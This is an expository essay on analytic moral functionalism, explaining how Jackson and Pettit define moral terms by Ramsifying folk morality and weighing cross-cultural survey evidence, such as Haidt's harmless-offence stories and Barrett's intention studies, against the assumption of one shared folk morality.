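# Cross-cultural variation in moral judgment and the assumption of one shared folk morality

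## How moral functionalism defines moral words

Analytic moral functionalism is a theory in metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. It holds that a word such as "right" or "wrong" gets its meaning from its place in a theory that ordinary people share, much as "checkmate" gets its meaning from the rules of chess. Philosophers call this shared theory folk morality. It is largely implicit, in that it guides how people judge, reason and act, though few of them could write it down. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed moral functionalism in the 1990s.

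Surveys might confirm or refute moral functionalism, which is not usually true of theories of meaning. If the meaning of moral words depends on a shared theory, it matters whether people in different societies share one. Psychologists and anthropologists have gathered a good deal of evidence on this, from villagers' verdicts on short stories to millions of people's answers to dilemmas online. Web text and the language models trained on it are another source. How much this evidence matters depends on the details of the definition.

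### Defining a word by its place in a theory

The technique comes from the philosophy of science. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), the American philosopher David Lewis argued that there is a general way to define the new words a scientific theory introduces. He called these words T-terms, and called the theory's other words, which people already understood, O-terms. O-terms need not describe anything observable.

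The easiest illustration is a murder mystery from Lewis (1972), *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*. A detective assembles the household and explains that X, Y and Z plotted together to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these three names before, and the detective never explains them. They still understand the names because the story gives each one a role. X is whoever did the things the detective ascribes to X. If it then emerges that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all of it, and that no other three people did, the listeners must conclude that X is Plum.

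To turn this into a method, Lewis wrote the whole theory as one long sentence. He then replaced each T-term with a variable and put "there are things such that" at the front. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey devised this step, so philosophers call it Ramsifying the theory and call the result its Ramsey sentence. A set of things that makes the Ramsey sentence true is called a realizer of the theory, and the member of the set that fills a particular term's place is also called a realizer. Lewis defined each T-term as the name of whatever fills its place in the theory's only realizer. On his account, a term names nothing if nothing comes close to fitting, or if the theory has several realizers. "Phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, names nothing because nothing comes close to fitting.

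Lewis was mainly interested in words for mental states. He proposed collecting the platitudes of everyday psychology, the claims about sensation, belief and behaviour that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows, and treating them as a scientific theory that introduced the words "pain", "belief" and "desire". "Pain" then names whatever state has the causes and effects that pain has according to the platitudes. If physiologists find that a certain neural state has those causes and effects, then pain is that neural state. Lewis called this story of the words' origin a myth, but he hypothesised that mental words mean just what they would mean if it were true.

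### The three kinds of clause

Jackson and Pettit treat moral words the same way in their handbook chapter, *Moral Functionalism*. Their opponents from the start were non-cognitivists, who think that moral sentences express attitudes and do not describe anything. Reviewing their 1995 paper, Van Roojen (1995) wrote that they hoped to defeat non-cognitivism by explaining what beliefs about rightness or fairness are about and how such beliefs connect with motivation.

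Jackson and Pettit treat folk morality as a long conjunction of three kinds of clauses. Input clauses go from facts described in non-moral terms to moral verdicts, such as that killing is typically wrong or that inflicting suffering is bad. Internal clauses connect moral terms with one another. Jackson and Pettit's example is that a person ought to take the best option open to them. They concede that many people reject this because the best option can be extremely demanding, but those people probably accept some other internal clause, such as that the best option is always at least permissible. Output clauses go from moral judgments to behaviour. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

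Now let T(M₁, …, Mₙ) be the whole of folk morality, with M₁ to Mₙ standing for all its moral terms. The Ramsey sentence is

(∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) T(x₁, …, xₙ)

In words: there are properties that stand in the relations folk morality describes, both to one another and to the non-moral world. The definition of "right" follows from it:

y is right if and only if (∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) [y has xᵢ & T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

Here xᵢ is the variable that replaced "rightness". To be right is to have the property that fills the rightness place in folk morality. Jackson prefers a version that uses mature folk morality, the theory people would reach after full debate, instead of the one they hold today. Lewis's definitions also require that there be only one realizer. Jackson and Pettit's formula omits this requirement, but the example below keeps it.

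In *Red, Bitter, Best*, a review of Jackson's 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, Yablo distinguishes two pieces of knowledge that are easy to confuse. It is true by meaning alone that an act is right if it has whatever property meets a certain condition, but people may have to find out which property that is.

### A toy morality, worked through

Imagine a village whose entire folk morality has two moral terms, "right" (in the sense of "morally all right") and "wrong", and four clauses:

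1. Beating someone for amusement is wrong.
2. Feeding a hungry stranger is right.
3. Every act is either right or wrong, and no act is both.
4. Villagers who believe that an act is wrong tend not to do it.

The first two are input clauses, the third is internal and the fourth is an output clause. To Ramsify the theory, we replace rightness with x₁ and wrongness with x₂. The Ramsey sentence is: there are properties x₁ and x₂ such that every beating for amusement has x₂, every feeding of a hungry stranger has x₁, every act has exactly one of the two, and villagers who believe that an act has x₂ tend not to do it. We can then define "right" with no moral words on the right-hand side of the definition. An act y is right if and only if there are properties x₁ and x₂ that meet these four conditions and y has x₁.

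The next job is to look round the village for a pair of properties that fits. Suppose there are four candidates, and that observation of the villagers gives these results:

| Candidate for "right" / candidate for "wrong" | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| does not lower the village's total happiness / lowers it | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| costs the doer nothing / costs the doer something | fails | fails | fits | fits |
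| quiet / noisy | fits | fits | fits | fails |
| feeding a hungry stranger / beating someone for amusement | fits | fits | fails | fits |

The second pair fails because beatings are free and suppers cost money. Quiet and noisy fit the input clauses, since beatings in this village are loud and meals are silent, but they fail because villagers still do things they know are noisy, such as hammering, singing and calling the cows. The last pair lists the acts that the input clauses mention. It fails clause 3 because mending a roof is on neither list and so would be neither right nor wrong.

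Only the first pair remains. Rightness is defined as whatever property fills the first place in the theory, and observation shows that, in this village, the property of not lowering total happiness fills it. Rightness in this village is therefore that property. This result also covers acts that no clause mentions. For example, mending a neighbour's roof is right, despite the noise, because it does not lower total happiness.

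Four clauses are far too few. "Anything other than a beating for amusement", paired with its opposite, would also pass all four tests, and it is absent only because the example limits the candidates. More clauses would rule out such rivals. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* makes the general point that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizers but more likely to have none.

### When nothing fits perfectly

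Suppose a villager feeds a hungry stranger, who regains his strength and burns down the granary, so that total happiness falls. Clause 2 is now false of the happiness pair, and no candidate satisfies the whole theory. Does "right" still refer to anything?

Lewis faced the same problem with his detective, who might get one detail wrong, such as putting Y in the attic at 11:17 when the true time was 11:37. Strictly, the story is then true of nobody, but it would be absurd to conclude that X, Y and Z do not exist. Lewis therefore let each name refer to whoever fits the story best, provided that one candidate fits better than any other and fits well enough. In *Moral Kombat*, a recent defence of this family of views, Elliott and Isserow call such a candidate the best deserver of the role. Jackson and Pettit compare this to the discovery that atoms can be split. Physicists had thought that atoms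 were indivisible, and when that proved false, they dropped that belief but continued to believe in atoms.

In the village, the happiness pair is still the best deserver, so "right" still refers, clause 2 is slightly false, and feeding that particular stranger was wrong. The villagers' moral theory contains a mistake, and they can state the correction in their own moral words.

How to measure nearness is less clear than the example suggests. For the platitudes of psychology, Lewis suggested replacing the conjunction of all of them with a looser sentence that is true when most of them are. If we do the same in the village and count three clauses out of four as "most", the happiness pair passes, but so do the quiet and noisy pair and the bare list. The three differ in how badly they fail. The happiness pair goes wrong over one supper, whereas the noise pair fails clause 4 all day and the list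 leaves nearly everything people do without a verdict. Some clauses may also matter more than others, and nobody has supplied a formula that settles the weights. Lewis admitted that near-realization is hard to analyze, though he thought it easy to understand.

This tolerance has a limit, and a philosopher can accept the whole analysis and still conclude that nothing is right or wrong. One argument for that conclusion, which Jackson and Pettit describe and reject, relies on a very strict output clause, under which believing that an act has the property guarantees wanting someone to do it. Perhaps no property meets that condition. Jackson and Pettit reply that moral language is too useful to be about nothing, and that something must come close enough to filling its roles.

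The same account explains why the role of "obligatory" is more than a list of the acts that people call obligatory, a reading Elliott and Isserow warn against. The role also includes the links between "obligatory" and other moral words, and the part that judgments of obligation play in what people do. The property that best fits all of this may leave out some acts on the list, which would then be merely permissible, or even wrong. A complete catalogue of a society's moral opinions would therefore be evidence about what its moral words refer to, but would not be enough to settle it.

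### In what sense people hold the theory

If hardly anyone can recite folk morality, we need to explain how anyone can hold it. Jackson's answer appears in *Folk Psychology and Tacit Theories*, a correspondence from 2005 published by Jackson, Mason and Stich. The letters are about everyday psychology, but their central comparison, with grammar, applies equally well to morality. Fluent speakers easily tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, but most cannot state the rules they follow. Grammarians worked out the rules by asking speakers for verdicts and looking for the pattern. Because this was hard work, the theory can't have been explicit. But grammarians didn't need brain science to do it, so the pattern must have been in the speakers' own judgments.

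Jackson distinguishes a folk theory, such as folk morality, from the brain processes behind it. People can locate a sound because their brains respond to small phase differences between the two ears, but a person who reports a noise on the left is not talking about phase. Similarly, folk morality is the pattern in people's moral judgments, whatever brain processes produce it.

Kelby Mason and Stephen Stich replied that traditional grammar books are incomplete, and that readers fill the gaps with the linguistic ability they already have. They also doubted that anyone could separate the person's theory from the brain's in the way Jackson needs. Brandom (2006), in the graduate seminar notes *Jackson—Week 6*, raises a related difficulty about morality. A well-brought-up person has a practical skill in applying moral words to new situations. Ramsification can use that skill only to the extent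 that someone can state it as principles, and Brandom finds no argument in Jackson that this is always possible. The worry seems fair. Grammar is an encouraging but limited precedent, since grammar books still depend on readers' linguistic ability after centuries of work by grammarians.

Because the theory is implicit, it may not match the platitudes that competent speakers accept when someone puts them into words. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, notes that people pick up truisms from religion and popular philosophy and repeat them sincerely, without using them when they apply moral words. He suggests instead watching how people use the words and asking what theory their practice implies, or, more easily, describing cases and collecting verdicts. Jackson also declines to equate a folk theory with its platitudes. A questionnaire about general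 principles and a set of test cases could therefore yield two different folk moralities from the same people, and on Jackson's view the cases would usually be the better guide.

### Why anyone holds the view

Jackson and Pettit's first argument concerns how people argue about ethical theories. Utilitarianism, for example, holds that the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness overall. Critics object that it would sometimes permit punishing an innocent person, which is a complaint about input clauses. They also object that it always requires the best act, however demanding, which concerns an internal clause, and that nobody could live by it, which concerns output. Utilitarians answer by trying to show that these clashes disappear on reflection. Jackson and Pettit argue that if utilitarians succeeded on every point, they would have nothing left to prove. Moral functionalism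 explains this, because a theory that made all the clauses true would correctly identify what the moral words refer to.

Moral functionalism also plausibly explains how children learn moral words. Parents point to examples of good and bad behaviour, show how one moral judgment bears on another, and make clear what someone who calls an act wrong should then do. These lessons cover the three kinds of clause. A Croatian speaker who has had similar lessons can mean by "moralno dobro" what an English speaker means by "morally good", even if neither has heard the other's phrase.

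The third argument is that the definition of "right" above implies that moral facts depend on non-moral ones. Nearly all philosophers accept that two acts alike in every non-moral respect must be alike morally. (They say that the moral "supervenes" on the non-moral.) If one act deserves punishment and another does not, the two must also differ in some non-moral way. Many theories simply assert this. It follows from the definition because the defining condition contains no moral terms, so the non-moral facts settle whether an act meets it.

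In his 1998 book, Jackson also argues in the other direction, from this dependence to the conclusion that moral properties are descriptive. For any moral sentence, we can describe each possible world in which it is true, completely and in non-moral terms, and join the descriptions with "or". The resulting sentence is true in exactly the worlds where the moral sentence is true, since otherwise two worlds could match in every non-moral respect and differ morally. Doing the same for the word "right" gives a non-moral description that necessarily covers all and only the right acts. Brandom, who quotes the argument at length, objects that there may be uncountably many possible worlds, in which case no language anyone could use contains the sentence. This is a problem for the disjunction but not for the definition by role, which needs only a finite theory. The definition also gives speakers with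 finite minds a way to pick out the property, which the disjunction cannot do.

The most direct objection is that input clauses look like moral opinions, not truths about meaning. In *Against analytic moral functionalism* (2000), Nick Zangwill uses the case of Hermann Göring, who denied that all human beings have equal moral standing. Zangwill argues that Göring's view was monstrous but that he was not confused about the meaning of a word. Jackson and Pettit would ask what fixes the meaning of "wrong" if not how people apply it, reason with it and act on it. They note that people can disagree about which substances are poisonous only because they agree on what it takes to be poisonous. And since the best deserver need not satisfy every clause, a speaker can reject even an important one and still be talking about the same thing as everyone else. This is a good reply to Zangwill as long as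 Göring accepted most of the other clauses.

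## The assumption of one shared folk morality and what would refute it

One man can reject an important clause of folk morality and still be talking about the same thing as everyone else. A society that rejects many clauses is a harder case for moral functionalists, because they think the clauses give moral words their meaning. Suppose the people of a second village, like those in the earlier example, condemn beatings for amusement and approve of feeding hungry strangers. But their folk morality has an extra clause, that breaking an ancestral custom is wrong even when it hurts nobody. If custom forbids the beatings and allows the meals, the property that best fits "wrong" in this village is being against custom. In the first village, which has no such customs, it was lowering total happiness.

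A man in the second village mends his neighbour's roof on a day when custom forbids work, and total happiness does not fall. People in the first village call this right, and people in the second call it wrong. If each village's words refer to whatever fits that village's theory, both groups are correct and they do not disagree. In a similar case from Robinson, one person says that footballers may punch the ball to pass it and another says they may not, but the first is thinking of Australian football and the second of soccer.

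Jackson and Pettit want moral disagreements to be about more than words. They count those over abortion, mercy killing and the claims of future generations among the most important that people have. They argue that people cannot guarantee a shared meaning just by intending to use "right" as others do, because people can intend something and fail. Someone who hears that a boxer lost on a TKO may believe it with only a rough idea of what a TKO is. He will then probably ask what it means, which would be pointless if he already meant what boxing fans mean. A typical English speaker also has no intentions at all about Croatian moral words.

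Some words keep the same reference even when people's theories about the thing they refer to differ widely. Robinson points out that a person who thinks water always puts out fire is mistaken, since magnesium burns underwater, but is still talking about water, because the word is anchored to the natural substance people have always used it for. The official rules of Australian football anchor its name in much the same way. Words for looser social arrangements, such as "marriage" and "chief", have weaker anchors, so their reference depends more on what each speaker has in mind. Robinson finds nothing in Jackson's work to show that moral words have a strong enough anchor. If they lack one, people's moral theories have to determine what the words refer to, and those theories need to agree.

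### Jackson's hope of convergence

In his 1998 book, Jackson did not rely on people's moral opinions already agreeing, but on mature folk morality, the moral theory they would eventually reach through debate. He modeled that debate on a procedure from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Jackson hoped this would lead to some kind of consensus.

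A few pages later, in a passage Robinson quotes at length, Jackson says he has been writing as if the whole community will come to accept a single network of clauses. He thinks current folk morality already includes a commitment to this, because people would not bother to argue about morality unless they thought enough reflection could settle their disagreements. (Surveys would have to show whether most people do think so.) He admits that convergence might not happen, but he proceeds on the assumption that it will, which he calls "what I hope and believe is the truth of the matter".

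If Jackson is wrong, there will be several mature folk moralities, and their adherents will mean different things by moral words to the extent that the theories differ. He would then treat rightness as relative, so that an act would be right for one moral community or another, with no further question of whether it was simply right. He defines a moral community as people who would all reach the same mature theory by reflecting on today's folk morality. Such a community need not match any nation, religion or language, so neighbours could belong to different communities and people in distant countries could belong to the same one.

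This makes it hard to know who belongs to the same community today, and Robinson develops this difficulty into a dilemma for Jackson. Robinson also notes that the communities get smaller and more numerous as reflection leaves more questions open and people's answers to them become less correlated. For example, if ten yes-or-no questions stayed open, there could be 1,024 communities if the answers were unrelated, but there would be only two if everyone's answer to one question predicted their answers to the other nine.

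Disagreement in a survey does not show that people would fail to converge on a mature folk morality, because a survey records what they think now, before the long debate that Jackson imagines. But Jackson cannot dismiss present opinion. He writes that people settle moral arguments by appealing to tenets they already share, for instance that refusing to testify for a friend would betray the friendship. He thinks sensible moral discussion would be impossible without such benchmarks. He also believes that people largely agree about "the general principles broadly stated". Robinson questions why, if the tenets people share now give them a common subject, a theory that nobody yet holds should decide what that subject is. Surveys can at least check Jackson's claim that people largely agree now.

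### Two replies to moral disagreement

In their 2023 handbook chapter, Jackson and Pettit ask how moral words can have shared meanings when people disagree so much about ethics. They offer an optimistic and a pessimistic reply. The optimistic reply is that, after enough reflection, people would agree very substantially on the key clauses. To those who doubt this, they point out that philosophers still publish books and give talks about ethics, and so must think they have some chance of convincing people. This is weak evidence, because a philosopher can hope to convince an audience in Sydney without expecting to convince everyone, and many such hopes have been disappointed.

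Jackson and Pettit's pessimistic reply is to accept that people do not all give the key moral words exactly the same meanings, and that time will not change this. There may be several consistent theories with many similar clauses but "not enough uniformity" for the words to mean the same in each. Jackson and Pettit think people who held these theories would still have real disagreements on many issues.

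For example, suppose the people of the two villages argue about whether last night's beating was wrong because they disagree about whether it was for amusement. Beatings for amusement are wrong on both meanings of "wrong", so the argument is real. When they argue about the roof, the two meanings give different answers, and the argument is merely verbal. Jackson and Pettit consider such verbal disputes a significant drawback, though perhaps an unavoidable one.

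Jackson and Pettit deny that this problem is peculiar to moral functionalism. On any theory, people have to find out what a word means, which is why compiling a bilingual dictionary takes fieldwork. Expressivists need to check that speakers of another language express the same favourable attitude with the word that seems to mean "good". Followers of G. E. Moore think that moral words name special properties that no other words can pick out. They need some assurance that foreigners' words name the same properties, which Jackson and Pettit suspect would be especially hard to get.

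They are right that no theory can guarantee shared meanings, but they don't mention that the theories differ over what counts as evidence that meanings are not shared. Suppose two societies condemn very different things. An expressivist can say that "wrong" means the same in both, because both use it to condemn, and that their attitudes still conflict. For a moral functionalist, the same facts are evidence that the societies mean different things by "wrong". Moral disagreement is therefore a bigger problem for moral functionalism than for some rival theories. Philosophers press this objection with Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment about a planet where people use moral words much as people do here but have a different moral theory.

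### Whether philosophers can speak for everyone else

Jackson's method was to consult intuitions about possible cases, often his own. He said he favoured serious opinion polls where necessary, but "often we know that our own case is typical". Stich and Weinberg (2001) called this assumption singularly implausible in *Jackson's Empirical Assumptions*.

Stich and Weinberg's main moral example was convergence, the belief that reflection can settle moral disagreements. They found it astounding that Jackson credited ordinary people with this belief. A significant number of their own undergraduates claimed to be moral relativists. They also suspected that people often absorb moral and religious views from their culture too deeply for critical reflection to dislodge them.

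They were also unimpressed by Jackson's idea of a poll, since he had described presenting cases to a philosophy class as a kind of fieldwork. The students in such a class attend elite universities and have chosen to study philosophy. They usually answer in public, which discourages dissent, and the teacher asking them already has firm views about the right answer.

The criticism of classroom polls is convincing. The evidence from relativist undergraduates is less convincing, because it also comes from students at one university and because folk morality is largely implicit. A student who claims to be a relativist may still argue that a grade is unfair and expect the teacher to see why. The only survey figures Stich and Weinberg reported were about knowledge, not morality, and later studies have cast doubt on them.

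Some evidence also supports Jackson. Dunaway, Edmonds and Manley (2013), in *The Folk Probably Do Think What You Think They Think*, asked philosophers to predict the results of four surveys with a reputation for being surprising. One described a company chairman who approves a profitable programme without caring about its effect on the environment. People were more likely to say that he affected the environment intentionally if the effect was harmful than if it was beneficial. About 79% of the philosophers predicted this result, and between 84% and 93% were right about each of the other three.

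Liao's *Are Philosophers Good Intuition Predictors?* reanalysed the data to see how individual philosophers had done. Of the 237 who made at least three predictions, only 48.1% got all of them right. Among those who had not heard of any of the surveys beforehand, 41.7% did. Philosophers predicted the results well as a group, but an individual philosopher would quite often get something wrong. The four surveys also did not compare societies, so they provide little evidence about whether a philosopher in Canberra can speak for people in a distant village.

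In the correspondence by Jackson and colleagues, Stich raised the matter with Jackson again, this time with Mason. Stich and Mason asked what would follow if intuitions varied substantially and systematically between groups, such as cultures or age groups. Jackson answered that the groups would have different concepts, unless people were confused. His example was a liquid that resembles water but has a different chemical composition. He said that people who insisted it was water would have a different concept of water from his.

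If moral judgments vary systematically, this answer lets Jackson keep his account of how moral words get their meanings, but he has to give up the assumption that those words mean the same thing for everyone. He later became more cautious, at least about knowledge. In *On Gettier Holdouts*, he argues that there is no single answer to how philosophers should react to people who do not share their verdicts on some famous cases.

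The exception for confusion also needs more explanation than Jackson gave it. He promised to return to it, but the letters ended in 2006 before he did. If philosophers can call any awkward verdict confused, no survey will ever count against them. Jackson did distinguish between departing from other people's norm and departing from one's own concept, which suggests a rough test. People who have misapplied their own concept should change their verdict when someone explains the case more clearly or reminds them of what they said about similar cases, while people with a different concept should keep theirs.

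Even this test may be hard to apply. Stich and Weinberg suggest that moral intuitions may come from a stock of remembered examples, such as parables, rather than from anything much like a theory. Recent experiences could bring different examples to mind, so the same person might judge the same case differently on two occasions without being confused.

### Five ways groups can differ

Suppose that most people in one society say it is wrong to help a dying man end his life, and that most people in another say it is all right. At least five kinds of difference could explain this:

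1. Factual beliefs. People in the first society think that patients like this often recover.
2. The weight they give to shared principles. Both societies value life and want to relieve suffering, but the first puts life ahead of relief and the second does the opposite.
3. The principles themselves. The first society believes that only God may end a life, and the second has no such principle.
4. What counts as a moral matter. The second society leaves the manner of a person's death to family custom and sees no moral question in it.
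5. What a moral claim asserts. People in the first society mean that the act is wrong for anyone, anywhere. People in the second mean only that their own community accepts it.

A difference in factual beliefs does not change the meaning of "wrong". Both societies might accept the input clause that it is wrong to help someone die who could recover, and disagree only about whether this patient could. If a doctor convinces the first society that he cannot, its verdict should change, but the clause stays the same. Researchers can test for this kind of difference by stating the facts in the story and checking that people accept them. This test is harder to apply when the belief is that the dead man's spirit will suffer, because a doctor cannot settle that question.

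Differences in how societies weigh principles are only a partial threat to the assumption, because they change verdicts only when the principles conflict. If each society judged acts by adding up points, the first might subtract three points for ending a life and add two for relieving great suffering, while the second subtracted two and added three. Helping the man to die would then score −1 in the first society and +1 in the second. Both would still condemn killing a healthy man for his money, which relieves no suffering, and approve of giving a patient painkillers, which ends no life.

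If folk morality includes the weights given to life and suffering, the two societies have slightly different theories, and "wrong" may refer to a different property in each. If it includes only the vaguer claims that life and suffering matter, the societies share a theory, but that theory does not settle the hard case, and more than one property may fit "wrong" equally well.

A difference in principles is a more direct threat, because the principles are themselves clauses. One extra principle may do no harm if the same property remains the best deserver, but in the second village the clause about custom was enough to change which property that was. Robinson imagines two people arguing about euthanasia. One says that his whole concept of what is right makes human life sacred, while the other's concept is based on well-being and autonomy. Robinson suggests that they may well have different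 moral concepts, though he thinks they still disagree in a sense.

Agreement on a broad principle can also hide moral differences. People everywhere might accept that killing is typically wrong but make very different exceptions. Robinson doubts that people share a concept if they accept the same principles but persistently disagree about how to apply them.

Before anyone can write down a Ramsey sentence for a society's folk morality, someone has to decide which of the society's rules belong to it, and differences over what counts as a moral matter arise at this stage. Robinson illustrates the problem with two anthropologists who study an imaginary people. One calls its two leading figures the king and the prime minister, and the other calls the same two the high priest and the king. Someone studying an unfamiliar code of conduct may likewise wonder whether it is a morality, a religion, a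 political tradition or an elaborate form of etiquette, and Robinson thinks there is sometimes no clear answer.

Two folk moralities may look nearly the same if researchers leave out rules about food and mourning, and very different if they include those rules. The threat to shared meaning therefore ranges from slight, if the other society's word just covers a few more acts than "wrong" does, to severe, if the society has no word with a role close enough to count as a translation.

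Differences in what a moral claim asserts are the hardest to detect, because two groups could differ in this way and still give the same verdict on every case. Robinson draws a comparison with two people who disagree about whether Vegemite is delicious, when each is only reporting a personal taste. If people in one society use "wrong" to report what their community rejects, outsiders who call the same act acceptable may not be contradicting them. How serious this is depends on how central the commitment to a single answer is to folk morality. If that commitment is one clause among many, something could be the best deserver without satisfying it. But if it determines what kind of claim people are making, two groups with identical lists of right and wrong acts could still mean different things.

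### How much overlap is enough

To count against one shared folk morality, a difference between groups should persist when people agree on the facts, not result from confusion, and be large enough to affect what moral words mean. Nobody has said how large that is. Jackson and Pettit write of "enough uniformity" but give no threshold. In 1998 Jackson wrote that people mean different things to the extent that their theories differ, which suggests that sameness of meaning comes in degrees.

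The number of clauses two societies share does not settle whether they have the same best deserver, meaning the property that best fits the clauses. They could agree on 95 clauses out of 100 but disagree on the five that determine whether happiness or custom fits best. They could also agree on only 70 and still have the same best deserver, because the other 30 do not affect which property fits best.

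Small differences in meaning may not matter much. The philosophy blog post *Conceptual Differences* (2004) imagines Martians who learn English and take "knowledge" to mean justified true belief. Most philosophers think knowledge requires something more, but the Martians' mistake would hardly ever show in ordinary conversation. The post expresses uncertainty about what sharing a concept involves, and says there is nothing bad about people understanding the same word in slightly different ways. That seems reasonable for "knowledge", where the differences appear mainly in contrived examples. But differences in the meaning of "wrong" would be more likely to appear in arguments about abortion and mercy killing, where Jackson and Pettit most want people to be arguing about the same thing.

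## Short moral stories judged in different societies

People's verdicts on cases are usually a better guide to folk morality than the principles they state, so researchers write a short story (a vignette) and ask people in several societies to judge what the character did. They usually change one feature of the story and keep the rest the same. A researcher visiting the two imaginary villages might tell some people in each that a man mended his neighbour's roof on an ordinary day, and tell others that he did so on a day when local custom forbade work. If only one village judged the second man more harshly, she would have found the clause about custom without asking anyone to state it.

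### Harmless but offensive acts

In the 1980s, psychologists disagreed about how far morality extends. Elliot Turiel and his colleagues held that people everywhere treat an act as a moral matter only if it involves harm, rights or justice, and treat other rules as conventions. Richard Shweder and his colleagues thought that morality covered much more in some cultures. They found that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar treated rules about food and dress, including a rule that widows must not eat fish, as universal moral obligations. Turiel's side replied that people there believed fish stimulated a woman's sexual appetite, so that a widow who ate it would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans presumably also think it wrong to insult a spouse, so on this reply the two societies differed only in their factual beliefs.

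Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to avoid this reply by using stories in which nobody gets hurt. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but doesn't because he is busy. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks it and eats it. The researchers did not use this last story with children. For comparison, they included a story with an obvious victim, in which a girl pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him.

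They interviewed 360 people in Recife, in the poor north-east of Brazil, in Porto Alegre, in its richer south, and in Philadelphia. Each city supplied 30 poorer and 30 better-off adults, and as many children aged ten to twelve. The better-off adults were all university students. Two of the questions mattered most. One was whether anyone should stop or punish the person in the story. The other described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were all right or one of them was bad. Averaged over the five harmless stories, adults answered as follows:

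| City | Stop or punish: poorer adults | Stop or punish: students | Bad custom anywhere: poorer adults | Bad custom anywhere: students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recife | 63% | 35% | 70% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre | 57% | 34% | 64% | 29% |
| Philadelphia | 63% | 19% | 63% | 14% |

Class made more difference than country. In the same part of Philadelphia, 80% of the poorer people interviewed outside a McDonald's wanted someone to stop or punish the family that ate its dog, compared with 10% of the University of Pennsylvania students. Differences between cities were large for children but not statistically significant for adults on either question. In Philadelphia, class coincided with race, since the poorer participants were all black and the better-off ones all white. But the class gap also appeared in Porto Alegre, where everyone interviewed was white.

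Factual beliefs do not explain the gap. In 87% of cases, adults named either no victim or only the person who did the act, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they saw harm. The kissing story worked least well as an example of a harmless act, since most adults thought of some harm it might cause. When Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers of people who had called an act harmless but offensive, 60% of the poorer Philadelphians and 10% of the students still said it was a bad custom anywhere.

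The Philadelphia students called the acts wrong in any way 40% of the time, compared with 85% for the poorer adults, so much of the gap is a difference in principles. Another part is a difference in what people count as a moral matter, because some called an act wrong but accepted it as another country's custom.

The question about foreign customs may also have measured people's willingness to judge other societies. Only half of the students in Recife and two-thirds of those in Philadelphia said that pushing children off swings would be a bad custom, compared with 83% and 87% of poorer adults. The students may have taken moral claims to hold only within a community, which would be a difference in what a moral claim asserts, or they may have been reluctant to criticize foreigners. To allow for this, Haidt and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 100 on how sharply they distinguished the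 swing story from the harmless stories. In Philadelphia, students averaged 51 and poorer adults 24. The gap was smaller in Recife, where the averages were 24 and 13. The evidence that poorer people have a broader morality is therefore stronger in Philadelphia than in Recife.

Jackson said that moral communities need not match nations or languages, and he would have to allow for a result like this. If the difference is deep enough to change what "wrong" means, then people in one neighbourhood of Philadelphia mean different things by the word, and the students there share a meaning with students in Brazil. Haidt and colleagues concluded that researchers who compare only university students will overestimate the agreement between countries.

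### How much intentions matter

If a man takes someone else's bag, most people in Los Angeles want to know whether he mistook it for his own. To test whether this is true everywhere, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) questioned 322 people in ten societies for *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, such as the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in western Ukraine.

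Each participant heard four stories about a man who hits someone, poisons a well, steals a bag or breaks a food taboo. In some versions he acted on purpose or had a motive, and in others he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and what others would think of him, each on a five-point scale. Across the ten societies combined, intention or motive multiplied the odds of a rating one step harsher by about five. The factor was 20 for theft and seven for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo.

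The effect was strongest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Barrett and colleagues found no significant effect overall among the Himba or on Yasawa. The societies varied most over theft and least over food taboos. Barrett and colleagues had expected any variation to be greatest for food taboos, because earlier Western studies had found that intentions matter least in judgments about taboos.

A second set of stories gave a man an excuse for hitting someone. In every society people judged him less harshly if he was defending himself, or if he needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire. Mental illness, or a mistaken belief that he was breaking up a real fight, largely excused him in Los Angeles but not at all on Yasawa. No society excused a man who believed that hitting weak people was a good way to toughen them up. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a weak form of moral objectivism may be nearly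 universal. But in that story the man's community disagreed with him, so someone who thought that "wrong" meant only "against the community's standards" would also have condemned him.

Most of this variation is in the weight people give to shared principles. All ten societies accept that circumstances can excuse a harmful act, but they differ over which circumstances count and how much. If people in one society really gave no weight to whether someone poisoned a well by accident, they would be using a different principle from people in Los Angeles, one that leaves out intention.

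The Yasawans' answers may not show this. Anthropologists have reported that in some Pacific societies it is improper to speculate about other people's reasons. Stich (2013), in *Do Different Groups Have Different Epistemic Intuitions?*, lists such norms among the reasons why people's answers may not match their intuitions. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, a 2016 post on the website Cognition and Culture, Dan Sperber noted that the Yasawans gave theft, poisoning, assault and taboo-breaking nearly the same mild rating. He suspected that they thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. Barrett replied that differences in how people interpreted the stories might explain "some, much, or all" of the variation.

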